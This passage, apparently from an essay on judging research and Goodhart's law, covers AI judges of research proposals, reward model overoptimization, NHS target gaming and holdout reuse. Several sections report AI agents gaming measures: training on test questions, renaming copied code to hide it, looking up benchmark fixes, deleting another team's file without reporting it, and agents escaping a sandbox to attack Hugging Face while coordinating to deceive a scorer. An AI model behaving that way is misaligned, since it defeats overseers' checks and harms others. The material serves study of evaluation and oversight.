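and the correlation between one panel's score and the true quality is √r. For the 2014 experiment, r was roughly 0.5, so a panel's score could have had a correlation of at most about 0.71 with quality. Averaging the scores of two panels would raise this to 0.82 but double the work. Even these figures are optimistic, because judges can share a mistake, and averaging doesn't remove mistakes that every judge makes.

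The same limit applies when we test an AI judge by comparing it with experts. Even a perfect judge would sometimes disagree with the experts, because they are sometimes wrong.

### How AI judges compare

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write several proposals for each of a set of research questions. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

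Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time. Afterwards, agreement rose to 68%, counting only scores in which a researcher had strong confidence. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with the pair who had held a separate discussion, so the rise can't be explained only by people giving way to their partners. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread a proposal, which a short conversation can fix.

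For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and almost all the models scored close enough to 50% that their results could be due to chance.

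How well could a perfect judge do? Suppose that the benchmark's answer and a researcher's answer each have the same chance, q, of being right, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77

which gives q ≈ 0.87. A perfect judge would then score about 87%. The limit may be somewhat higher, because Baig and colleagues filtered the benchmark's answers more strictly than the researchers' individual scores. Either way, the limit is well above 60%, so noise in the experts' answers doesn't explain the models' poor results.

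Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are all among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. A researcher might prefer a proposal that strays from the question but is more likely to teach us something.

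Two other models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance, although they were among the best on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so these results can't show which model judges proposals best.

Models have improved much more clearly on LMCA, the benchmark of conceptual arguments that Todd cites as a sign of progress. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as 560 short texts that defend a position, with 1,461 arguments against them. Experts use a detailed rubric to rate how good each argument is, so they don't have to decide whether the position itself is correct. Epoch AI describes a model's score as the correlation between its ratings and the experts'.

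Cooper and colleagues estimate that a perfect judge would score about 85 out of 100, because the experts' ratings are noisy. By the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.72 between two experts, compared with roughly 0.5 at NeurIPS. The detailed rubric may help experts agree, and it is probably easier to agree about one argument than about a whole paper. Four to six people checked their agreement by independently rating about 50 of the arguments and then discussing them for seven or eight hours in total.

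One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the arguments, and many have no second rating. A high score therefore mainly means that a model agrees with Cooper. The best models were well below the limit in August 2026, but Cooper and colleagues loosely expected them to start reaching it in about a year. That is somewhat sooner than Todd's forecast for models to match experts.

The difference between the two benchmarks may arise because a judge rating an argument has most of the relevant material on the page, while a judge choosing between research proposals has to predict which experiments will work and which results will matter. Much of the knowledge that helps with those predictions comes from having tried similar things before.

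METR added tasks of both kinds to its November 2026 tests, alongside the coding tasks it uses to track the length of jobs AI can complete. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, had models design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That is clear progress, but the bar was apparently not very high. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

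### AI-written papers and human reviewers

If AI models still struggle to judge research, human reviewers could judge what AI produces. An early test involved the AI Scientist, a system that carries out a machine learning project and writes it up. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes how its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a machine learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. They gave one paper scores of 6, 7 and 6, which were high enough for acceptance and placed it in the top 45% of submissions. The other two papers scored too low to be accepted.

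Three papers are too few to support a strong conclusion, and workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference. Acceptances can also be misleading when papers are easy to produce. If each of fifty poor papers has an independent 5% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one gets in is 92%. A developer could then announce the acceptance without disclosing the rejections.

*FARS* (2026) shows how easily a paper can get a high average rating by luck when it has only one reviewer. Human reviewers wrote 282 reviews of 140 papers by an automated research system. Sixteen papers reached an average rating of 6, and fourteen of those had only one review. Those fourteen were 31% of the 45 papers with a single review, whereas only 2% of the 95 papers with two or three reviews reached 6.

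Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave up blind review to get better-informed judges. They found two teams who had written papers for NeurIPS but not yet published them, and gave each team's research question to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful computers, but it couldn't look up the answer because nobody had published it. Members of each team then reviewed the agent's paper on their question as if for the conference.

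The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas were similar to the authors' own. But they dropped their best ideas after small, weak tests and then presented the failures as findings. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. A repeat of one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way.

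These reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they could recognise a weak test that an outsider might have accepted. They also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but think the papers were too poor for bias to explain the result. Two projects are too few to show how often agents fail, and several newer models have come out since.

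Some faults are almost impossible to find in a finished paper, even for an expert. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study by Luo and colleagues of hidden errors in the methods of two AI research systems. Half of the cases had such an error, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Audits that used only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, compared with 81.5% for audits that also used the records of the work. A principal with a limited budget may therefore learn more from having someone check the code and logs than from having another person read the paper.

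Reviewers can learn more about a paper or proposal if they score its qualities separately. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six AI models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals based on work published up to 2025. Experts then reviewed some of them alongside papers researchers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and were furthest behind in how likely they seemed to succeed. A single score could have hidden that difference, especially if good presentation made the reviewers more generous.

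The proposals that resembled no human paper got the worst reviews. *IdeaTaste* suggests that these were weak ideas rather than missed opportunities. That is probably true of most of them, but experts can also underrate unfamiliar ideas, and their reviews can't show which rejected ideas would have worked.

### Work made to please the judge

A judge who sees only the finished work rewards whatever makes it look good. An agent can exploit this without lying, for example by writing confidently. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, reports that AI reviewers give inflated scores to papers written by AI, reward confident overclaiming, and mark down papers that disclose risks. An author can therefore lose marks for disclosing a limitation, and an agent that learns from such reviewers has a reason to leave it out.

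*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) found that rewording only the abstract raised AI reviewers' ratings of more than 60% of the papers tested. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers. That was the highest rate among several deliberately deceptive set-ups, and it does not show how human reviewers would have done.

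The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied show how work can answer a reviewer's criticisms without fixing the underlying weaknesses. AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the agents' drafts and found many of the faults that the human experts later found. But the reviewers listed the most serious faults in long lists with trivial ones, and the agents treated them all much alike. When a reviewer said the evidence was too weak for a claim, the agents usually narrowed the claim or added a caveat, and kept the weak experiment. Each change answered a criticism, but David Africa, who reviewed one of the final papers, found that paper "dense and heavily hedged". Kirgis and colleagues saw no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their results.

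Training can make this much worse, because developers can use a rubric as the reward in reinforcement learning. An AI judge awards points for each rubric item an answer meets, and the total is the model's score. Suppose a rubric for literature reviews gives a point for discussing limitations. A stock paragraph saying that more research is needed will earn the same point as a careful discussion, so the model may learn to add that paragraph to every review. Longer answers also have an advantage, because each extra paragraph is another chance to earn a point. The developer could instead require each review to name the study that would most change its conclusion if it turned out to be wrong, and deduct points for naming the wrong study. That is harder to fake, but only if the judge knows the field well enough to tell whether the review named the right one.

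Developers can also try to train a better judge. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* finds that simple fine-tuning (a short round of further training on examples) can improve how well models evaluate arguments like those in LMCA. It proposes using the method to build reward models, which supply the scores in reinforcement learning. A judge that does well on a fixed set of arguments may still fail in that role, because a model in training will produce thousands of new arguments and learn to favour whichever kinds score best, including any that the judge overrates.

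One precaution is to have a second judge that the agent never works with. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, the system's own AI reviewer gave its papers 5 out of 5 for how easily a reader could verify them, while two outside models gave 4.3 and 2.8. The comparison is imperfect because the system's own reviewer could see the records of the work and earlier drafts. But a principal who relied on that reviewer alone would have had no reason to doubt the score.

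The agent also shouldn't choose which judge's verdict counts. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents several outside reviewing tools. The most lenient tool recommended accepting early drafts, while the other tools and the agents' own reviews were much more critical. Both agents gave the favourable review too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

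## How scores rise without the work behind them

A score can rise without better work even when nobody is trying to game it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four ways a measure can stop tracking the goal once people select by it or act on it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Only the adversarial kind requires an agent whose aims differ from the principal's, so a high score on disappointing work doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

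### Luck in the winning score

The *regressional* effect arises because picking the highest score also tends to favour proposals whose scores were raised by luck. Suppose a funder has 100 proposals, each with a score equal to its true quality plus a random error. Quality and error both average zero, follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of one unit. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 units. The highest of 100 scores averages about 2.5 standard deviations, or about 3.5 units, above the mean.

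Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the quality to expect behind a score. When the averages are zero, it is

expected quality = score × Q / (Q + E)

where Q and E are the variances of the quality and the error. Here they are equal, so the winner's expected quality is half its score, or about 1.8 units. The other half is luck, and no one has cheated. If a second panel scored the winning proposal afresh, it would probably get about 1.8, and the funder might wrongly conclude that the proposal had got worse.

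Choosing by score still helped a great deal. A proposal picked at random would have an expected quality of zero, and a funder who could see true quality would get about 2.5. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a similar example of a basketball coach who picks players by height alone. The tallest candidate is probably better than average but probably not the best. AI developers do something similar in "best-of-n sampling", where a model writes, say, 100 answers to a question and a scoring program picks one.

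Manheim and Garrabrant say that no imperfect measure can avoid this effect, but a principal can allow for it by using the formula to shrink each score towards the average. This can change which option ranks first when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one proposal gets 3 from a single reviewer, and another averages 2.5 from four. Averaging four reviews cuts the variance of the error to a quarter. The first proposal's expected quality is therefore 3 × ½ = 1.5 and the second's is 2.5 × 1/(1 + ¼) = 2, so the funder should choose the second.

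All this assumes that huge errors almost never happen. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are more common than very large differences in quality, the highest scores can go with worse results. Suppose a clerical slip adds 20 points to one score in a thousand. With 100 proposals, there probably won't be a slip, and the winner's expected quality is still about 1.6. With 10,000 proposals, about ten will have slips and one of those will win, so the winner's expected quality falls to about 1.1.

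### Pushing a measure too far

The *extremal* effect appears when selection reaches cases unlike those where people first saw the measure track the goal. Taller basketball players tend to be better, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. In an AI example from Gao and colleagues, a scoring program trained on examples where longer answers were always better will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

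They also measured what happens when an AI system optimises an imperfect score harder and harder. They studied reward models trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model's preferences instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those preferences, optimised a language model for a proxy's score, and checked how the gold score changed.

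The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. Two formulas fitted its path well:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start, and is the square root of a standard statistical distance, the KL divergence. The number α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how strongly it later does harm. For best-of-n sampling, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score peaks when d = α/(2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of about 22,000 raises d to 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.75, although the proxy score would have kept rising.

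Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Luck alone can't explain the fall, because under the regressional formula a higher score always goes with higher expected quality. They attribute the fall mostly to the extremal effect. Larger proxy models and more data delayed the fall, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point did no more than stopping early would have. They calculate that training a new reward model on fresh judgements several times along the way should help more, though it would not reduce the effect of luck.

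These experiments used GPT-3 models and a program in place of human judges, so they did not capture the mistakes that real people make when they judge answers. Later work has mostly extended the result. Some newer methods train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds that the position of the peak must depend on how many comparisons the proxy learned from, so the right amount of optimisation does too.

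*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) says that reward hacking persists even when a program checks the result, such as whether code passes its tests, instead of a reward model scoring it. A program that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to a sound derivation and to a correct guess with invented reasoning.

### Acting on the wrong cause

A *causal* effect occurs when someone changes something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine pupils whose marks on one test are a good guide to their marks on another. If a teacher trains every pupil in exam technique, marks on both tests may rise, but each set becomes a poorer guide to the other, because technique was part of what linked them and it now varies less between pupils. In AI, informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to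 reward length. A language model can then score higher by padding its answers without making them more informative. Length never improved the answers here, whereas in the extremal case it did up to a point.

In the standard *adversarial* example, a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more snakes than before. This pattern is common. Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak to manipulate a measure deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that could. AI agents have since started manipulating measures deliberately.

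### Targets in English health care

The best-documented human case comes from the National Health Service (NHS). From 2001 the government gave each English hospital trust, the local organisation that runs one or more hospitals, a yearly rating of zero to three stars, and it soon rated ambulance trusts too. The ratings depended mainly on a few key targets, mostly about waiting times. The government publicly named the trusts with no stars, and the chief executives of six of the first twelve lost their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call the system "targets and terror".

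The reported results were impressive. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had waited more than a year for planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of those waiting in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings.

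Official figures for 2004–05 put 96% of emergency department patients within the four-hour limit, but in a survey only 77% of patients said they had been. Faulty memory may explain some of the difference, but Bevan and Hood also list several kinds of gaming. Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring them. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until the department could be sure of seeing them within four hours, which may have delayed those ambulances in reaching other people. Even so, the survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, so patients had noticed an improvement too.

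Some trusts reported false figures. The National Audit Office found that nine had inappropriately altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records, though in some cases junior staff were following incorrect procedures. Elsewhere, the figures were accurate but did not show serious harm to patients. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years, and that is probably an underestimate.

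The ambulance service provides the clearest evidence of how much of the improvement was real. Its main target was to reach 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that three of 32 English trusts met the target in 2000–01, before star ratings, and 26 of 31 met it in 2004–05. Wales had the same target but no star ratings, and its share of these calls reached in time stayed below 60%.

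In about a third of English trusts, inspectors found signs that staff had "corrected" response times. Normally the number of responses declines fairly smoothly from one second to the next, but these trusts recorded suspiciously many just under eight minutes and few just over. The inspectors estimated that the corrections added at most 6 percentage points to a trust's result. Since some trusts had improved by as much as 20 points, Bevan and Hamblin conclude that much of the improvement was real.

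That conclusion is reasonable, but the estimate covers only altered times. Each trust also decided which calls were life-threatening, and the share ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff at many trusts alleged that colleagues reclassified calls to suit the response time, although inspectors found hard evidence of this at only one. Some trusts allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people in time. That would make the average response faster but leave rural patients worse off.

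Faster responses were also only a means of saving lives. By one estimate, 6% of patients who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital survived when an ambulance came within 14 minutes, and 8% to 10% would survive if it came within five to eight. But the star ratings did not include survival, so they couldn't show whether it had improved. Staff commonly felt that saving a patient after arriving in 8.01 minutes counted as a failure.

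The ratings also show how closely effort followed the targets. Less urgent calls had no eight-minute target, and the share that ambulances reached in eight minutes barely changed. Bevan and Hood warn that a trust already doing better than the target gains little by staying there, and if the government bases next year's target on this year's result, doing too well makes the next target harder to meet. Soviet factory managers knew this, so a sensible one exceeded the plan by 5% but never by 25%.

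In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed their figures. They suspect that the share was growing, because honest managers saw others do better by gaming. Critics wanted the government to abandon the whole system, but Bevan and Hood reply that the alternatives have well-known problems too. Bevan and Hamblin argue that a measure nobody has a reason to game is unlikely to change anything, so anyone who wants a measure to matter should plan for gaming from the start.

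### Counting papers

Publication counts create similar incentives in science. The EA Forum's entry on Goodhart's law gives the example of a university that promotes researchers according to how many papers they publish. A researcher could split one good study into three incomplete papers, or send flawed work to a journal with low standards. Splitting the study triples the count without any false statements, but other scientists then have to read three papers to learn what they could have learned from one.

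Counting citations instead of papers would make it less rewarding to split work into several papers, since three thin papers may get no more citations than one good one. But researchers can cite their own work or agree to cite each other's. Citations can also mislead without any gaming. A widely used method may collect thousands, while an important result in a small field collects a few dozen. A committee that chooses the most cited of a hundred candidates will also tend to choose someone whose subject happened to be popular.

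### AI agents that train other models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do part of an AI researcher's job. Each agent was given a small, partly trained language model and ten hours on one powerful chip, and was asked to raise the model's score on one of seven benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and health advice. Agents could use almost any method, but they could not train on the test questions, alter the scoring program or submit a different model. An AI judge looked for violations, and any run it flagged got only the score of the model the agent had started with.

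When Rank and colleagues tested more agents and audited every run, they found 23 violations by five agents. The agents had at first seemed to respect the rules, as their written reasoning often mentioned the ban on test questions and most looked for other data. The most common violation was training directly on the test questions. Some agents copied test questions into their code and called them "synthetic" examples, and others studied the test and wrote training material to match it. After several failed attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted a model that someone else had already trained, and admitted this in a note in its code.

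Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score (23.2%) and the most violations (12 in 84 runs). Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, but their results support this only weakly. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no violations, while Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 broke the rules and scored only about 10%. The judge may also have missed some violations and wrongly flagged others.

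Even the honest gains were less impressive than they looked. The untrained models averaged 7.5%, often losing marks because they put correct answers in the wrong format. Rank and colleagues raised this to 18.1% without any training by including a few worked examples in the prompt. Much of the agents' improvement may therefore have come from teaching the models to format their answers correctly. That is a useful skill, but anyone who read the score as a measure of mathematical or scientific ability would overestimate the improvement.

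AI developers have found similar problems in their own work. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin) describes a model at Poolside whose score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 20% over a weekend of training, to about 64%. That would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The team became suspicious because its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped, and they soon found that the model could access information about the solutions.

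Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, audited Claude Opus 4.8 on the same benchmark. In 63% of the tasks it solved, the model had looked up the existing fix instead of working one out. Its score dropped sharply when Cursor removed access to the answers. The benchmark is meant to measure how well a model can solve new problems, and it did not measure that in those cases. The model's behaviour was not obviously wrong, though, because a programmer who finds a ready-made fix has usually done a good job.

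### How much AI models differ

In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of risky behaviour in AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the company's reward hacking test, which runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. A model fails if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or oversteps a limit. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared storage area. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

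| Model | Share of scenarios gamed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four models with openly available weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Every model was tested on the same scenarios, so differences in how developers build or train their models must explain much of the range from 0.8% to 62.8%. A company choosing an agent has good reason to look at these results, but small differences mean much less. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the test can't reliably separate it from several models with similar scores.

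An older test, the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found a narrower spread among 13 models, with gaming rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. It also compared two closely related DeepSeek models on identical tasks. The one trained mainly by reinforcement learning gamed the tasks substantially more often, which fits the idea that heavy optimisation for a score encourages gaming, though the two models may differ in other ways.

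A rate from tests like these does not predict how often a model will game ordinary work. Gray Swan's scenarios contain deliberate temptations, and most everyday tasks probably offer fewer. A model might also behave better when it suspects it is being tested. But even a low rate matters when an agent does many tasks. If an agent gamed 0.8% of its tasks, independently of one another, the chance of at least one case in 100 tasks would be 55%.

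Attempts to game a test can also affect systems outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Faisal reports that the agents had been exchanging messages about how to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

### Luck, loopholes and deceit

A principal who sees only the final score can't tell whether it reflects luck, a loophole or a lie, and each needs a different remedy. A lucky team has done nothing wrong, so new rules and punishments won't help. The principal should instead collect more data, shrink the scores toward the average and expect last year's winner to do less well this year. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured also involved no deception, and the remedy there is to stop optimising earlier or improve the reward model.

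An agent that uses a loophole raises its score in a way that the rules or the set-up allowed. The hospital that delayed follow-up appointments reported its waiting times for new patients truthfully, so rechecking those figures would have found nothing. The target needed to cover follow-up patients too. For AI agents, developers can often change the environment instead. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, asked agents running two older, open models to improve a machine learning program, and left the scoring code where the agents could edit it. The agents tried to change the scoring in about half of the runs. When a protected copy of the code did the scoring, none of their attempts succeeded, though the runs took roughly 25% to 31% longer.

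Atinafu and Cohen counted any change to the scoring code as an attempt, so some attempts may have been mistakes. Protecting the scorer would have prevented mistakes just as well, so nobody would have needed to work out what the agent intended. But this kind of remedy closes only one loophole at a time. In a separate set of scripted attacks, protecting the scorer did not stop a program from training on the test data, and blocking the test data did not protect the scorer.

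Intent matters more when the agent has broken a clear rule, and PostTrainBench shows how hard intent can be to establish. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the questions of one benchmark, apparently because its public files label them as training data. A better label might have prevented this. In another run, the same model wrote that it must not use a certain paid service to generate data, but used it for that purpose more than four hours later. Rank and colleagues think the instruction had probably dropped out of the model's context, in which case a reminder would have helped. But Claude Opus 4.6 once renamed the functions in test problems it had copied, which made the copying harder to notice. That looks much more like concealment, and better labels or reminders would not be an adequate response to it.

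Benchmark organisers may also have to deal with dishonest people. Terminal-Bench, which tests how well agents use a computer's command line, treats reward hacking by an agent separately from cheating by the person who submits it. An AI judge reviews every successful attempt for reward hacking, and the submitter can challenge its findings. A submitter cheats by altering the benchmark to gain an advantage or by slipping the agent information about particular tasks. The organisers use automatic checks of the set-up to catch cheating and rely on other users to report what those checks miss.

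Preventing deceit requires independent checks of the records, and consequences when they turn out to be false. The ambulance service had neither for years. Inspectors identified Wiltshire's trust as one of the worst offenders in their first investigation of altered response times. Control room staff there were still altering times up to three years later, after at least two changes of leadership. They changed the times of nearly 600 of the most urgent calls between April 2005 and July 2006. A national audit in 2006, prompted by whistle-blowers at one trust, found that six of the 31 trusts had not recorded response times accurately. The government's 2005 review of ambulance services had tightened the rule about when the clock starts, but recommended no checks for gaming.

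## Held-out outcome measures

A principal needs a held-out measure to detect a score that is accurate but misleading, because checking the records won't expose it. If the visible measure improves more than the held-out one, the difference shows how much of the visible improvement probably did nothing for the goal.

Suppose a school wants its pupils to get better at mathematics and judges this by a state test. It could check the result in four ways, listed from most to least similar to the state test.

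| Held-out measure | Example | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| New items of the same type | Unseen questions in the same format | Memorised answers |
| A different test of the same skill | Another publisher's mathematics test | Tricks that suit one test's format or favourite topics |
| A new setting | Working out quantities in a science lesson | Skills that pupils use only in mathematics tests |
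| The real outcome, later | Marks in a mathematics course two years on | Gains that fade or never mattered |

Close measures are easy to collect and interpret, but they share more of the visible measure's faults. If the state test never requires pupils to explain their reasoning, new questions in the same format won't either. Distant measures expose more of these faults, but a gap between their results and the visible measure's has more possible explanations other than gaming. The other publisher's test may cover topics that the school doesn't teach, and a pupil may struggle two years later because of a bad teacher. Later outcomes also usually come too late to guide the work, which is why surrogate outcomes are used in their place.

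The gap compares gains, so the principal has to take the held-out measure before and after the work. Otherwise, a held-out test that is merely harder will look like evidence of gaming. Small tests are also noisy. With 100 right-or-wrong items, chance typically moves a score near 50% by about 5 points and the difference between two such scores by about 7, so a 5-point gap means very little.

### How a held-out test wears out

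A measure stays held out only while the agent learns nothing from it, and every score the principal reports gives the agent some information. Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no items and the agent only guesses, so its true accuracy is 50%. The typical error in one submission's score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 points. The best of 100 submissions will beat the average by about 2.5 times that error, for a score of about 54%.

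An agent that uses the scores to choose its next submission can do much better. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject. The agent submits many sheets of random answers and keeps those that score above 50%. Then, for each item, it gives whichever answer most of the kept sheets gave. Each kept sheet agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. For the 1,000-item test, the expected scores are roughly:

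| Random sheets submitted | Best single sheet | Majority vote of the kept sheets | Either method on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 57% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% | 50% |

Ordinary analysis can have the same effect without any attack. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and held out half of the records. Their imaginary analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training half, and kept only those with a matching correlation in the held-out half. A simple rule based on the best 500 then scored over 63% on the held-out records, although no rule could have a true accuracy above 50% on random labels. Checking the attributes against the held-out half, which looks like good practice, made that half unreliable for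 measuring the rule's accuracy.

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, deals with this by splitting its hidden test in two. Competitors see their scores on one part throughout the competition, and the other part decides the final ranking. This protects the final ranking but not the public one. Kaggle also limits how often people can submit and rounds the scores, but Blum and Hardt show that rounding to five decimal places does almost nothing to stop their attack.

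Their own remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it is a clear improvement:

1. Score the new submission on the hidden items.
2. If it beats the best score so far by more than a fixed step, round it to the nearest step and report it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, report the old best again.

With a step of one point and a best score of 70%, submissions that score 70.4% and 55% both get the answer "70%". The random sheets in the attack would therefore reveal very little. Blum and Hardt prove that, with k submissions and n hidden items, the Ladder's error grows no faster than (log k / n)^(1/3). On a leaderboard that reports every score, the error can grow like √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √(k/n) by 10 and (log k / n)^(1/3) by only about 1.3.

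The Ladder also seems to do little harm to honest competitors. Blum and Hardt used it to rescore 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition, and the rankings barely changed. Their version sets the step automatically by testing whether each improvement is larger than chance would usually produce. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found that the Ladder can overfit severely when the hidden sample is small, which is when a principal most needs to reuse that sample.

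A leaderboard only has to track the best score. Researchers often want to ask many different questions of the same hidden data, and Dwork and colleagues designed a method called Thresholdout for this:

1. The analyst works freely with the training data and asks how well some idea performs.
2. A program computes the answer on both the training data and the hidden data.
3. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, the program reports the training answer.
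4. If they differ by more, it reports the hidden answer with random noise added, and takes one off a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

An analyst whose ideas hold up learns only that the two sets of data agree. The hidden data can therefore be used for an enormous number of questions, as long as few of them show overfitting. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy close to the truth. When Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the attributes a real link with the label, the analyst could still find a good rule. The answers are less precise, however, and with the threshold of 0.04 they could be off by up to four percentage points. Dwork and colleagues used weaker settings than their proof requires, so the experiment shows that the method can work in practice, but the proof's full guarantee doesn't apply.

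### When the wear is small

Real tests have often lasted better than this theory might suggest. Researchers had competed on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, for almost a decade when Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they report that accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs, but the models kept almost exactly the same order, and each point gained on the old test went with more than a point on the new one. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test, later gains should have carried over only partly. Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were probably a little harder, which would explain the lower accuracy.

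Kaggle's competitions show a similar pattern. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes a study by Roelofs and colleagues that compared the public and final rankings of more than a hundred of them. According to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), the public scores predicted the final rankings remarkably well. A likely reason, suggested by Blum and Hardt, is that people who act only when a new score is well above their previous best are in effect already using the Ladder.

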